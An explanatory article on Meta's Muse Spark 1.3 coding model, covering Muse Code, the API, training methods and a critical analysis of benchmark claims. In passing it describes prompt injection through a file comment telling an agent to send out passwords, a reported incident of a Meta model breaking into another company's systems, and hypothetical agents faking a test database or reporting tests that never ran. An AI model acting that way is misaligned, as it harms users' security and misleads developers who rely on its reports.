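# Muse Spark 1.3 for coding and agent work, through Muse Code and the Meta Model API

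## What Meta released in September 2026

On 2 September 2026, Meta released Muse Spark 1.3, an AI model for writing software and carrying out long tasks with software tools. It accepts text, images, video and PDF files and responds in text.

Muse Spark 1.3 is a closed-weight model. Meta does not release its weights, the learned numbers needed to run it, so customers send their requests to Meta's servers over the internet. Those servers receive every file the model reads, including any confidential code. According to *Muse Spark 1.3*, a page kept by the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, Meta has since released a newer model, Muse Wonder. In October Meta also published a model whose weights anyone can download, which it announced in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). Artificial Analysis labels 1.3 "deprecated", meaning that it now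 tests the model less often, but still lists it as available from Meta.

### The model, the coding agent and the API

A language model only produces text, so it needs other software to open files or run programs. Developers call this software the harness. It gives the model tools, instructions and memory, and carries out the model's actions. With a harness, a model can work as an agent, choosing an action, receiving the result and choosing the next action until the task is done.

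Muse Code is Meta's harness for programming, and it runs in the terminal. In August, IT-Online, a South African trade news site, described the first version as a beta that plans changes across large codebases, writes the code and then checks the results.

Developers can also use Muse Spark through the Meta Model API (application programming interface), which lets their own programs send requests to the model. They pay for each request. The API doesn't include a coding agent, so developers either write a harness or connect the model to an existing one. Meta's product page, *Muse Spark 1.3*, links to a recipe for a bot that works on the code-hosting site GitHub through OpenCode, a coding agent from outside Meta. The page also points people who want to try Muse Spark in tools they already have to OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models.

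Muse Code and the Meta Model API both use Muse Spark 1.3. The main difference is that Muse Code includes a harness, while API users supply their own. Someone who wants a bug fixed quickly will probably start with Muse Code, but a company that wants an agent inside its own product needs the API.

The harness can also affect how well the model works. Meta released Muse Code with the previous model, Muse Spark 1.2, and had trained the two together so that the model would perform best in Muse Code, according to a passage from Meta quoted in developer Simon Willison's blog post *Introducing Muse Code and Muse Spark 1.2* (2026). Meta reports training 1.3 across a varied set of harnesses. That ought to help people who use their own, though it doesn't establish how much performance they lose by leaving Muse Code.

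### One bug fix, step by step

Suppose a shop's software has a function that turns a typed price into a number. It replaces every comma with a point, so the European form "12,50" becomes 12.50. When a customer types "1,200.00", the function produces "1.200.00", which is not a number, and the program crashes. The developer opens Muse Code in the project's folder and describes the crash in a sentence.

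Muse Code sends the model that sentence, along with its own standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model reads and writes text as tokens, which are often parts of words, and Meta bills by the token. The model hasn't yet seen any of the shop's code, so its first useful output is a tool call, a structured request for the harness to do something, in this case to read the file that contains the price function. Muse Code reads the file and returns its contents. The model then makes another tool call to read the tests, which are short programs that run the function on known inputs and compare its results with the correct answers.

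The model now requests the obvious fix, which is to delete commas instead of turning them into decimal points, and Muse Code edits the file. The model then requests a test run. The price "1,200.00" is now correctly parsed as 1200, but an older test fails because the function returns 1250 for "12,50" instead of 12.5.

Muse Code passes the failure message back to the model, and the two numbers in it show what went wrong. The model requests a second edit that deletes commas only where the price also contains a point and otherwise treats the comma as a decimal mark. Every test now passes. The model writes a short summary for the developer instead of making another tool call, and the loop ends.

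The repaired function still has a fault. If a customer types "1,200" without cents, it will read the price as 1.2. The agent didn't catch this because no test covers that case. An agent of this kind can correct itself only where a test, an error message or a person shows it that something is wrong, so much of the practical advice on using one is about supplying better checks.

Before each reply, the model also generates reasoning tokens to work through the problem. Developers can control how much it reasons by setting the reasoning level. In its introduction to the API for developers, Meta says it bills these tokens as output and advises matching the level to the task. The two highest levels for which Meta reports scores are "xhigh" and, above it, "max". A task like the price function hardly needs either. Artificial Analysis measured about 10 seconds before the first token of an answer at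 xhigh and about 30 at max.

Everything in this exchange has to fit into the context window, the maximum number of tokens a model can take into account at once. *Models*, in Meta's API documentation, lists a window of 1,048,576 tokens for the Muse Spark family, which Artificial Analysis estimates is roughly 1,500 A4 pages. Fixing a small bug uses very little of that, but a job that runs for hours, with long test logs and dozens of files, can use a great deal. The input at each turn includes the earlier part of the exchange again, and Meta bills these repeated tokens at a lower rate, as cached input. Cached input can make up most of the total input in agent work, where each turn adds a little to a long history.

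The context window also holds text from different sources, including the developer's request and every comment in the files the agent has opened. If a comment is worded as an order, such as to send the project's passwords to a web address, the model may act on it. This is an example of prompt injection, where text in a file, web page or tool result is written as instructions to the agent that its user did not give.

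For a larger job, such as changing how forty files handle prices, the shop's main agent could start subagents that each do part of the task. Two subagents that edited the same file at once would overwrite each other's work, so each can have its own worktree, a separate working copy of a repository kept in Git, the standard program for tracking versions of code. Meta's product page links to a recipe for this arrangement. Muse Code works somewhat differently, using specialised background agents. IT-Online reported that in the August version these agents stay active for the whole session, so they don't have to gather the same information again for every new task.

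The developer also has to choose whether Meta may train on this text. On the standard tier, customers pay full price and Meta does not train on their prompts and outputs. On the contributor tier, they pay far less, and Meta may use both to train future models. In the API, the developer selects the tier through the model name, using `muse-spark-1.3` for standard and `muse-spark-1.3-contributor` for contributor, so it is easy to select the wrong tier when copying someone else's code.

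### From the first Muse Spark to version 1.3

Meta released the first Muse Spark on 8 April 2026. *Introducing Muse Spark* describes it as a model that supports tool use and several agents working together, and as the first in a family of models from Meta Superintelligence Labs, the company's unit for advanced AI.

Version 1.1 followed on 9 July. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1* describes a model built for agentic tasks, with large gains in coding and in the use of tools and computers. The Meta Model API launched alongside it. *Meta Sparks A Price War* called the API the company's first paid access to its models and contrasted it with Llama, the earlier model family that had made Meta known as the open alternative to OpenAI. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was already promoting the new models on price. Fortune (2026) quoted his post on X, which said the aim was strong agentic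 and multimodal models "at very low cost".

Meta released Muse Code on 5 August, together with Muse Spark 1.2. Campbell (2026) reported the launch for Engadget in *Meta introduces Muse Code, its take on a coding agent*. The release also introduced the contributor tier's steep discount, which Willison called "an interesting twist on pricing".

Muse Spark 1.3 came four weeks later, on 2 September. In the announcement, Meta credits the new model's greater ease of use to lessons from "months of broad adoption" of Muse Code and the API. At that point the API had been open to the public for only eight weeks and Muse Code for four. Meta may well have learned a lot in that time, but it had little opportunity to see how customers' long projects turned out.

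### The announcement of 2 September

Meta began rolling out Muse Spark 1.3 in Muse Code and the Meta Model API on the day it announced the model in *Introducing Muse Spark 1.3* (2026). Meta kept token prices the same as for version 1.2. Instagram, Facebook and Meta AI, the company's consumer assistant, were to get the model later, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Says Muse Spark 1.3 Beats GPT-5.6 Sol at Coding* (2026).

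At launch, customers could use the reasoning levels that earlier versions had offered, but Meta held back another level, max, until it had finished additional safety testing. It promised max "shortly" without giving a date. LiteLLM's *Day 0 support*, a guide to using the new model through a software library that connects programs to many providers' models, lists minimal, low, medium, high and xhigh as the levels that worked at launch. Meta's own table of results gave 1.3's scores at max, which customers could not yet use.

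Max was still unavailable on 4 September, when TechRepublic made the same complaint. By November it was available, and Artificial Analysis was measuring both max and xhigh through Meta's API. Tests by outside customers in the first days of September therefore show the model at xhigh or below, while Meta's launch table shows it at max.

Zuckerberg wrote on X that the update delivers "frontier performance almost too cheap to meter", using the industry's term for the strongest current models. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, called it the company's "biggest jump so far on model performance". TechRepublic quoted both men but qualified Zuckerberg's claim. The price per token had not changed, but Artificial Analysis found that the average task in its tests cost more with 1.3 than with 1.2, largely because agent tasks used more input tokens. Customers who budget from the price list alone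 could therefore underestimate their costs.

Wang was a little more measured in an interview for Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues*, calling the model "very competitive with frontier models". This was a fair description of its standing at the time in Artificial Analysis' overall ranking, where the xhigh version tied with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Google released a new model on the same day. That week, Anthropic also updated two of its models, and OpenAI said that its Astra model would follow soon.

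Wang also told Axios that he expects the improvements in usability to help with products Zuckerberg has promised investors, above all personal agents that "can work 24/7 on your behalf". Meta thus wants the model for a much wider public as well as for coders, and traits such as asking before a drastic step would matter at least as much to those users. Wang said that a "meaningful double digit" percentage of coders were choosing the contributor tier, which charges the least and gives Meta real programming work to train on.

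Wang said that, unlike other leading laboratories, Meta had "not yet had to pause" any work, and that it had put considerably more into safety and alignment, the effort to make models behave as people intend. Axios also described an earlier incident in which a Meta model under test broke into another company's systems after a contractor had given it internet access. According to TechRepublic, Wang told reporters that the incident had shaped the new release. He said Meta had made the model more resistant to prompt injection and had added safeguards that stop and ask for a person's approval before an irreversible action.

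## What Meta trained the model to do differently

Meta has published more about how it trained Muse Spark 1.2 than about how it trained 1.3, but the two are closely related. Muse Spark Open, the downloadable model that Meta released in October, is version 1.2 with extra safety training. It has the same base model as 1.3, according to *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), a post by the Meta team behind the AI programming library PyTorch. A base model is the result of the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns general patterns from a huge amount of data. Most of what 1.3 does differently from 1.2 therefore probably comes from later training, in which the model practises tasks and developers reinforce the behaviour they want.

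### Learning from successful runs

Meta's joint training of 1.2 and Muse Code included "rejection sampled harness trajectories and recipe optimizations for goals, compaction, and subagents", according to the announcement Willison quotes.

A trajectory is the full record of one run, including the task, every tool call, every result and the final answer. Rejection sampling usually starts with a task that a computer can check, such as a repository with a bug and a set of tests that fail because of it. The model attempts the task several times in the harness, and a program checks each result. The attempts differ because the model chooses its tokens partly at random. If three runs out of eight end with every test passing, the developers discard the other five and train the model on those three, which makes it more likely to act the same way again. Meta doesn't say how many attempts the model made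 at each task, or what a run had to achieve to be kept.

Small improvements of this kind matter more as tasks get longer. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and can never recover from a mistake. It would finish a ten-step task about 90% of the time, but a hundred-step task only 37% of the time. If its success rate per step rose to 99.5%, it would finish the hundred-step task 61% of the time. Real agents recover from some mistakes, as the agent repairing the price function did when a test failed. Training on successful runs that include such recoveries can teach the model to recover again.

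Rejection sampling can only be as good as the check it uses. The repaired price function passed every test and still read "1,200" as 1.2. A filter based on those tests would have kept that run, and the developers would have trained the model on a faulty repair.

The method also needs tasks of the right difficulty. If the model always fails a task, there are no successful runs to learn from, and if it always succeeds, it has little left to learn. *Meta releases Muse Spark 1.2 and Muse Code* (van Weelie, 2026), an article for the consultancy DataNorth, reports that Meta used Muse Spark 1.1 to help produce such tasks for 1.2. The older model generated difficult coding environments (practice settings for an agent) and instruction templates, then graded candidate solutions to build the training set. This produces a lot of practice material cheaply, but errors that 1.1 consistently misses when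 grading may carry over to 1.2.

### Keeping a long job on course

Meta trained 1.2 on jobs that included writing whole repositories, completing large projects from start to finish and "auto-research", in which the model does research itself. In a case study that van Weelie summarises, 1.2 spent up to 24 hours at a time improving small programs that run on graphics chips. It wrote each program, compiled it, measured its speed and tried again, making more than 1,000 tool calls in all. If each call added 2,000 tokens to the history, 1,000 calls would add two million tokens, nearly twice what the context window can hold.

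In context compaction, the harness has the model summarise the work so far when the history gets close to the context window's limit. The harness then replaces the older messages with that summary, and the agent continues with most of its window free.

The difficulty is deciding what to keep. In the shop's forty-file price change, the agent would need to remember which files it had finished, how to run the tests, and that the developer had told it to leave the tax code alone. It would also need a record of which approach had failed, or it might spend another hour on the same mistake.

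Rejection sampling can help a model learn to write better summaries. A run in which the summary drops something essential is more likely to fail, so the developers are less likely to keep it for training. Meta doesn't explain its compaction recipe in enough detail to confirm this. CometAPI, which sells access to AI models, similarly describes 1.2 on its blog as learning which information has to survive compression.

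Goal conditioning is meant to keep an agent from drifting away from its task. It generally means giving the model an explicit goal as part of its input and training it to choose actions that lead to that goal. A harness can repeat the goal throughout the task, including after compaction, so the model doesn't have to recover it from a request made hours earlier. Suppose the shop's agent finds a badly written date function in the twenty-third file. Rewriting it might be useful, but the developer asked for a change to prices. A well-trained agent would mention the function in its summary and go on to the next file.

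According to IT-Online, planning in 1.2 puts the work in order, goal conditioning maintains direction, and compaction preserves the knowledge needed to make further progress. In July, Meta had already described 1.1 as supporting all three techniques. It had also trained 1.1 to work as a main agent that delegates tasks, and as a subagent that keeps to its own part and goes back to the main agent when necessary. The August work seems to have tuned these abilities for Muse Code.

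### From one harness to many

A model trained inside one harness adapts to that harness's tools and instructions, and it may do less well when a customer supplies different ones. CometAPI makes this point about 1.2, and van Weelie expects the model's scores to be lower in a generic harness because Meta measured the gains in the harness it had used for training.

For 1.3, Meta reports adding more long coding tasks and varying the harnesses. One harness might let the model edit a file by giving the old and new text, while another expects a patch, a list of changed lines in a standard format. A third might offer only a command line. If the model practises the same kind of repair in all three, it can't rely on habits from one and has to read the descriptions of its tools, a skill that matters most to API customers.

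It is harder to tell how new this is, because Meta also said in July that it had trained 1.1 to adapt to "diverse harnesses", and demonstrated it in OpenCode. Meta doesn't name the harnesses it used for 1.3 or say how much of the training took place in Muse Code, so a customer with an unusual harness should still test the model in it.

For 1.3, Meta clearly still trains the model in harnesses and on long coding jobs, as it did for 1.2. Neither the product page for 1.3 nor Meta's account of the model's agent work mentions rejection sampling, goal conditioning, compaction or the use of an older model to generate training tasks. Meta may well have used all of them again, since they are useful and it already had the means, but this is a guess.

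Muse Spark 1.3 is very likely the same size as Muse Spark Open, which is built on the same base. In August, van Weelie noted that Meta had published no count of parameters, or weights, for 1.2. Meta has since said that Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion, or about 5%, are active for any one token. It hasn't published a figure for 1.3.

### Working with the person who set the task

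The most visible changes in 1.3 are in how the model deals with people. Meta says that it trained the model to ask a question when a request is ambiguous. The price function called for such a question, because a shop with customers in both Germany and the United States can't tell from "1,200" alone whether the customer means 1.2 or 1200. The agent chose a rule without telling the developer, when it could have first asked which countries the shop serves.

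Meta also wants the model to ask for help when it gets stuck. Suppose the shop's tests need a password for a test database and the agent doesn't have it. A poor agent might replace the database with a fake one that always returns the expected answer and report success. It should instead explain what is missing and ask the developer for it. Meta trained the model to ask for confirmation before taking consequential actions, too.

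These habits can be a nuisance on an overnight job, since a question asked at midnight may go unanswered until morning. Meta says that 1.3 adapts to whether the user prefers frequent updates or silent work in the background. But that preference concerns progress reports, and an agent working silently may still reach a question that only a person can answer.

The model should also be better at following every part of a long set of instructions. A developer might ask the agent to change how forty files handle prices, keep all the existing function names, add no new libraries, leave the tax code alone and record each change in a log. An agent that follows the other instructions but changes the tax code could do damage. Meta reports that 1.3 scored 57.8 on its internal index of instruction following in agent work, against 46.2 for 1.2. Some of this large gain may come from extra reasoning, because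 Meta ran 1.3 at max and 1.2 at xhigh. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 60.5 and Anthropic's Opus 5 scored 59.1 on the same index, which suggests that 1.3 was catching up on this skill.

Meta's announcement includes an example of how detailed such a request can be. The prompt asks the model to act as a mechanical engineer at a small aerospace firm that is designing an experimental "X-Wing" assembly. The model receives the results of an airflow simulation of the wing, along with a 3D design file, and has to write a draft report for the design team as a PDF with six named sections. The report must describe the simulation and its boundary conditions, summarise measures such as peak air speed and the forces on the wing, present two tables of results, discuss what the results mean for the wing's performance, and recommend improvements.

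Meta shows the cover page of the finished report, which lists the inputs, headline results and contents. It looks polished enough for an engineering meeting. A reader can check from the prompt whether all six sections are there, but would need the simulation data to check the numbers. The discussion is even harder to check. The prompt suggests shock formation as a topic, but shock waves form on a wing only when the air around it reaches the speed of sound. If the simulated flow was slower than that, a good report would state that there were no shocks. Another of Meta's examples requires similar judgement, as the model has to fix obvious mistakes in a bass guitar part while keeping the rough 1970s feel that the artist likes.

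People also change their minds while an agent is working. Suppose the developer asks for the price change, then asks in the same conversation why the checkout page is slow, and twenty minutes later types "leave the old version in place for now". The agent has to work out which task the message refers to. If it guesses wrong, it may undo a finished repair or leave the slow code running. Meta says 1.3 is more accurate at matching a new message to the right task, whether the user is correcting an earlier request or interrupting the current one.

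Finally, Meta trained 1.3 to judge its own knowledge and abilities more accurately, and to recognise when it has hit an obstacle "instead of hallucinating outcomes". If a missing library prevents the shop's tests from running, the agent should say that it couldn't run them. A false report that they passed would be worse than no answer, because the developer might then release untested code. Meta gives no figure for how often 1.2 made such false reports or how much less often 1.3 does.

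This behaviour would be hard to teach with the simplest form of rejection sampling, in which developers keep only the runs that pass the tests. They would throw away every run in which the agent correctly admits that it can't finish. They might also discard runs that stop to ask a question, unless a person or another model playing the user is there to answer. Meta must have rewarded something besides finished work to train these habits, but it hasn't said what.

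### Fewer tool calls and tokens

Meta's engineers also found that 1.3 made about 20% fewer tool calls than 1.2 and used about 25% fewer tokens to complete a task. If 1.2 made 50 tool calls and used 400,000 tokens on a job, 1.3 would make 40 calls and use 300,000 tokens at those rates. The average per call would fall only from 8,000 tokens to 7,500, so most of the reduction would come from making fewer calls. This fits Meta's promise of "fewer unnecessary turns and cleaner output" on its product page.

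Meta hasn't disclosed which tasks its engineers used, how many times they ran each one or how much the results varied. Variation matters because one very long run can account for much of the total. For example, an agent might use 100,000 tokens on each of nine tasks and 1.1 million on a tenth, where it keeps repeating the same steps. If the new model cuts the tenth run to 600,000 tokens and changes nothing else, the total falls by 25%, but a customer whose tasks resemble the other nine would save nothing.

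It also matters whether both models finished the work equally well. Meta trained 1.3 to ask for help and admit failure, and an agent that stops early to do either uses fewer tokens than one that keeps trying. Stopping may be the right decision, but someone still has to complete the task. TechRepublic reported two days after the launch that independent tests complicate Meta's efficiency claims.

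## How far the benchmark gains can be trusted

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, scored in a fixed way, for comparing models. Meta gives scores for Muse Spark 1.3 on ten benchmarks, alongside scores for version 1.2 and two leading models of the time, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Reasoning levels appear in brackets. Most scores are out of 100, but GDPVal-AA uses Elo ratings, as in chess.

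| Test | Muse Spark 1.3 (max) | Muse Spark 1.2 (xhigh) | GPT-5.6 Sol (max) | Claude Opus 5 (max) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Coding** | | | | |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | 75.4 | 55.0 | 73.0 | 74.0 |
| SWEAtlas CodeBase QnA | 59.4 | 46.2 | 53.5 | 52.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.8 | 82.9 | 88.8 | 86.7 |
| **Agent work** | | | | |
| GDPVal-AA v2 (Elo) | 1754 | 1615 | 1710 | 1824 |
| JobBench | 64.9 | 61.6 | 45.4 | 65.7 |
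| OSWorld 2.0, partial credit | 66.9 | 47.6 | 62.7 | 68.3 |
| OSWorld 2.0, complete successes | 32.0 | 17.9 | 27.3 | 31.4 |
| DeepSearchQA | 90.3 | 85.9 | 93.1 | 90.4 |
| Agentic IF Index (Meta's own) | 57.8 | 46.2 | 60.5 | 59.1 |
| AutomationBench | 49.6 | 38.2 | 46.7 | 50.3 |
| **Long context** | | | | |
| MRCR, 256K–512K tokens | 98.5 | 66.3 | 91.5 | – |
| MRCR, 512K–1M tokens | 98.1 | 55.5 | 73.8 | – |

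Muse Spark 1.3 beats 1.2 in every row of the table. Compared with Opus 5 and Sol, it does best at coding, where it has the top score on two tests and ties with Sol on the third. It also leads on long context, though Meta gives no score there for Opus 5. Opus 5 beats it on all six agent tests, mostly by about a point, except when OSWorld is scored on complete successes only. Sol beats it on two, DeepSearchQA and the instruction-following index.

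### What the tests ask a model to do

DeepSWE, from the company Datacurve, has 113 long programming tasks in 91 active open-source repositories. Datacurve wrote the tasks from scratch and never submitted the solutions to those repositories, which makes it less likely that a model saw the answers in training, according to the research organisation Epoch AI. The agent works alone in a sealed environment with no internet access. A program written for each task then checks whether the software behaves correctly, however the agent wrote it. On Datacurve's public leaderboard, each model attempts every task four times, and its score is the share of attempts that pass. An attempt that runs out of time counts as a failure.

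The current version also makes cheating harder. The grader takes only the agent's finished changes and tests them in a separate environment, so an agent can't pass by tampering with the test software. *DeepSWE v1.1*, which describes the update, compares scores before and after it. Most models' scores changed by only a few points, but GPT-5.5 at medium reasoning rose from 48% to 54%. Changing how the same tasks are run and graded can therefore move a score by more than the gaps between the top scores in Meta's table.

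Each DeepSWE task is worth about 0.9 points. Muse Spark 1.3's gain over 1.2 is about 23 tasks, which is far too large to be luck. Its lead over Opus 5 is fewer than two tasks and could easily be luck.

Terminal-Bench 2.1 has 89 tasks that an agent carries out on a command line, such as building a program from source code or repairing a broken server. Automated tests mark each task as passed or failed. The rise from 82.9 to 88.8 amounts to about five more tasks passed.

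SWEAtlas CodeBase QnA, from the data company Scale AI, tests whether a model understands an existing codebase. In the earlier shop example, a question might be which parts of the checkout would break if the price function returned whole cents. The agent has to explore the repository and write an explanation, and graders compare the explanation with a list of points that a good answer should cover. Muse Spark 1.3 beats Sol by 5.9 points on this test, its clearest lead in coding.

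OSWorld 2.0 tests whether an agent can operate a computer. It has 108 tasks in real desktop and web applications, and a skilled person typically needs about 1.6 hours for one, according to Epoch AI. Each task has an average of 27 checkpoints, some of which count for more than others. The partial score is the average share of checkpoints an agent passes. A complete success requires passing all of them, so an agent that passes 26 out of 27 earns most of the partial credit but fails the task.

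Muse Spark 1.3 raised the share of complete successes from 17.9% to 32.0%, or from about 19 tasks to 35. That is a big improvement, but the agent still leaves about two out of three tasks unfinished or partly wrong. Its lead over Opus 5 on this measure is less than one task.

AutomationBench comes from Zapier, a company that connects business software. The consultancy IntuitionLabs describes it as 600 realistic business workflows, graded by fixed checks on the final state of the software rather than by a language model. Artificial Analysis runs its own version, described in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, in which an agent works in simulated copies of products such as Gmail, Slack and Salesforce. The agent earns credit for each objective it completes, but gets zero for the whole task if it breaks a guardrail. For example, it might issue the right refund and update the right record,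 but lose all its credit by emailing the wrong customer.

GDPVal-AA tests office work of the kind in Meta's aerospace example. Its 220 tasks come from 44 occupations, and the agent has to produce finished files such as presentations or analyses. Judges compare two models' files without knowing which model made which, and the results feed into an Elo rating. Under the standard Elo formula, a model that leads by *d* points should win 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) of comparisons. Muse Spark 1.3 leads 1.2 by 139 points, so it should win about 69% of comparisons between them. Opus 5 leads 1.3 by 70 points and should beat it about 60% of the time. Meta's table includes two other tests of similar work. JobBench grades 65 professional tasks against written criteria, and DeepSearchQA tests web research.

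MRCR tests whether a model can find and reproduce a particular one of eight similar passages in a very long text, such as the sixth of eight poems on the same subject. In the longest version, Muse Spark 1.3 scored 98.1, up from 55.5 for 1.2, the largest gain in the table. This improvement should help an agent find an instruction from several hours earlier. It doesn't show that the agent can work out how forty files relate to each other, because the answer to an MRCR question is always in a single passage.

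### How much of the gain comes from more reasoning

Like the instruction-following scores discussed earlier, the whole table compares 1.3 at max with 1.2 at xhigh, so it doesn't show how much better 1.3 is at the same level. This mattered most at launch, before customers could use max.

Artificial Analysis had early access to max and tested 1.3 at both reasoning levels, so on several tests we can separate the effect of the new model from that of the reasoning level. VentureBeat also published an xhigh score for OSWorld, which IntuitionLabs cites. In the next table, the first two columns differ only in the model, and the last two only in the reasoning level.

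| Test | 1.2 (xhigh) | 1.3 (xhigh) | 1.3 (max) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA v2 (Elo) | 1615 | 1709 | 1754 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 80 | 85 | 86 |
| Tau3-Bench Banking | 35 | 47 | 52 |
| OSWorld 2.0, partial credit | 47.6 | 57.2 | 66.9 |
| CritPt (research-level physics) | 18 | 26 | 25 |
| AA-LCR (reasoning over long documents) | 83 | 79 | 79 |

The new model accounts for most of the gain on Terminal-Bench, GDPval-AA and the banking test, in which an agent uses a bank's tools to deal with customers. It accounts for only half of the gain on OSWorld, where Muse Spark 1.3 scored 57.2 at xhigh, well below the 62.7 that Sol scored at its own highest level. A developer who tried the model on computer-use tasks in the first week of September would probably have found it weaker than Meta's table suggested.

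Meta's table has no xhigh score for DeepSWE, the test with the largest coding gain. If the new model accounted for between half and five-sixths of that gain, as it did in the four agent and coding tests above, 1.3 would score between 65 and 72 at xhigh. This is a rough guess, but even the top of that range is below both Sol and Opus 5, so 1.3 would lose its lead over them while still improving on 1.2 by a large margin.

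Meta reasonably used max, since it compared 1.3 with rivals that were also at their highest setting. Customers can now use max too, so the full improvement is available to them, but it takes more reasoning. Artificial Analysis found that 1.3 did 62% more reasoning at max than at xhigh on GDPval-AA, and 28% more on the banking test. On the physics test, max brought no gain.

In Meta's long-context result, 1.3 did far better than 1.2 on MRCR, which tests searching long documents. The table also shows 1.3 doing slightly worse on AA-LCR, where a model has to reason about what it reads. That drop may mean very little, since two days later Artificial Analysis announced that it had corrected errors in the test's answer key. But there is still no evidence that 1.3 improved as much at understanding long documents as it did at searching them.

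### How the harness affects the scores

Comparing 1.2 with 1.1 raises a similar problem. According to van Weelie, Meta ran each model in its maker's own coding agent for the August charts, with Muse Spark 1.2 in Muse Code, Opus 5 in Claude Code and an OpenAI model in Codex. This is a sensible way to compare products, since someone who pays for Opus 5 may well use it in Claude Code, but a poor way to measure how much a model has improved. Muse Code wasn't yet out when Meta released 1.1, so the harness probably changed along with the model.

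Meta reported a 6.7-point gain on Terminal-Bench from Muse Spark 1.1 to 1.2, according to Roboflow, a company that makes computer vision tools. Artificial Analysis ran its own tests under the same conditions for every model and found a gain of only 2 points, from 78% to 80% (*Muse Spark 1.2*, 2026). Some of the difference between the two gains may be chance, since the benchmark has only 89 tasks, but 1.2's training in Muse Code probably accounts for part of it.

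DeepSWE shows the harness's effect more directly. CometAPI reports that Muse Spark 1.2 scored 59.3 in Muse Code, while Meta's table for 1.3 lists 1.2 at 55.0. The lower score apparently comes from mini-swe-agent, the simple harness that Datacurve uses for every model on its leaderboard. If so, changing the harness shifted the score by about 4 points, three times Muse Spark 1.3's lead over Opus 5.

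Tenten's *Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 75.4* (2026), a developer-site article that draws on Meta's evaluation report, gives the best public account of how Meta tested 1.3. Meta ran 1.3 on DeepSWE at max in mini-swe-agent and took the other models' scores from Datacurve's leaderboard. All the models used the same harness, so DeepSWE is one of the fairer comparisons in the table. But the 1.3 score comes from Meta's own test, and on 4 September the public leaderboard didn't include 1.3. Tenten first described Meta's comparison as a leaderboard result and later corrected the article.

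Meta used the leaderboard's harness for DeepSWE, so its result seems more comparable with the leaderboard's than a reader's comment under the article allows. The comment argues that a company's own result and a leaderboard result aren't comparable even in principle, because the company chooses the harness and decides how to handle retries. Settings other than the harness could still differ. LLM Reference's *DeepSWE 1.1*, a collection of published scores, includes a 68.8 that Anthropic reported on 24 July, the day it released Opus 5. That score is probably for Opus 5, and if so, it is about 5 points lower than Datacurve's score for the same model, which suggests how much such differences might matter.

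Meta's scorecard also leaves out error ranges, while Datacurve publishes them for the models on its leaderboard. The 75.4% score is probably an average of several runs, because in a single run of 113 tasks, passing 85 would give 75.2% and passing 86 would give 76.1%. But the scorecard doesn't show how much those runs varied. Meta's earlier evaluation report, for Muse Spark 1.1, has appendices on harnesses, sample sizes and confidence intervals.

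On Terminal-Bench, the tie between Muse Spark 1.3 and Sol comes from two different set-ups. Tenten reports that Meta tested 1.3 in its own internal framework, while Sol's 88.8 matches the score OpenAI had published. The 82.9 for Muse Spark 1.2 also matches the August figure from Muse Code. If Meta reused that figure, the harness may have changed between 1.2 and 1.3 as well. Outside testing by Artificial Analysis supports the size of the gain. It scored both models lower than Meta did, but found a gain of 6 points at max, almost the same as Meta's 5.9.

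Muse Spark's lead on SWEAtlas is harder to judge. Scale's leaderboard includes results from mini-swe-agent and from products such as Claude Code and Codex, and Scale notes that a model can do better in its maker's own harness. Sol or Opus 5 might therefore close some of the gap when run in the software customers use.

Meta's method for choosing rivals' scores is fairly generous to them. For Muse Spark 1.3, it took the highest comparable score from its own tests, official leaderboards or the rival company. In April, Meta similarly promised in *Muse Spark Eval Methodology* to report the more favourable of a rival's published result and Meta's own attempt to reproduce it. But Meta acknowledges that when it has to run a rival itself, it may not find the best settings. Sol's 45.4 on JobBench is almost 20 points behind Muse Spark 1.3, although Sol is close to it or ahead on most other agent tests.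 Sol may really be bad at the JobBench tasks, or Meta may have run it with unsuitable settings.

Test conditions can affect Meta's own scores too. According to the software engineer Addy Osmani, some users noticed after the release of Muse Spark 1.1 that Meta might have run Terminal-Bench with higher resource limits than the standard test allows. This could raise the score, because a program that runs out of memory under the normal limits might finish with more. Osmani stresses that this was an observation by users and that nobody had audited the result. He asked Meta to publish its methodology along with its scores.

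### What outside testers found

Some of this suspicion goes back to Llama 4, Meta's model family from 2025. Critics accused the company of manipulating test results, and Fortune quotes a former Meta executive denying that Meta had trained models on test questions. A model trained on the answers can do very well on a public benchmark and then do poorly on new work. The best check is a private test whose questions the model's developers can't obtain.

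Muse Spark 1.3 gained 4 points over version 1.2 at the same reasoning level on the Intelligence Index, which Artificial Analysis calculates from many tests. At launch, 1.3 scored 61 at xhigh, compared with 57 for 1.2, and 62 at max. Version 1.2 had scored 54 four weeks earlier, but using that score would overstate the gain as 7 points because the index has since changed. The day after Meta released 1.2, Artificial Analysis (2026) updated the index with better grading models and a new version of the banking test. The old version had wrongly failed some agents that ran into a problem and then recovered. The update raised 1.2's score by 2.7 points, more than any other model's.

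The 4-point gain in the index score came mainly from agent work and science. The banking test contributed most, and Muse Spark 1.3 took first place on it at max, with 52%. At xhigh, the model's accuracy on a test of factual knowledge fell by 3 points because it declined to answer more often when unsure. It also gave fewer false answers, which fits Meta's claim that it trained the model to recognise what it doesn't know.

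On 4 September, Artificial Analysis (2026) changed the index again, doubling the weight of private test material to 40%. One addition was AA-Briefcase, a private test in which agents work on business projects that have thousands of source files and would take people several weeks. Muse Spark 1.3 came fourth on this test, behind Claude Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and OpenAI's new GPT-6 Astra. Meta ranked third among AI companies on the revised index, after Anthropic and OpenAI. If the model's launch scores had come mainly from memorised answers, it should have done much worse on a test it couldn't have seen. This is good evidence that its ability in agent work was real, but AA-Briefcase covers office projects, so it doesn't directly confirm the coding results.

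### How the model ranks in late 2026

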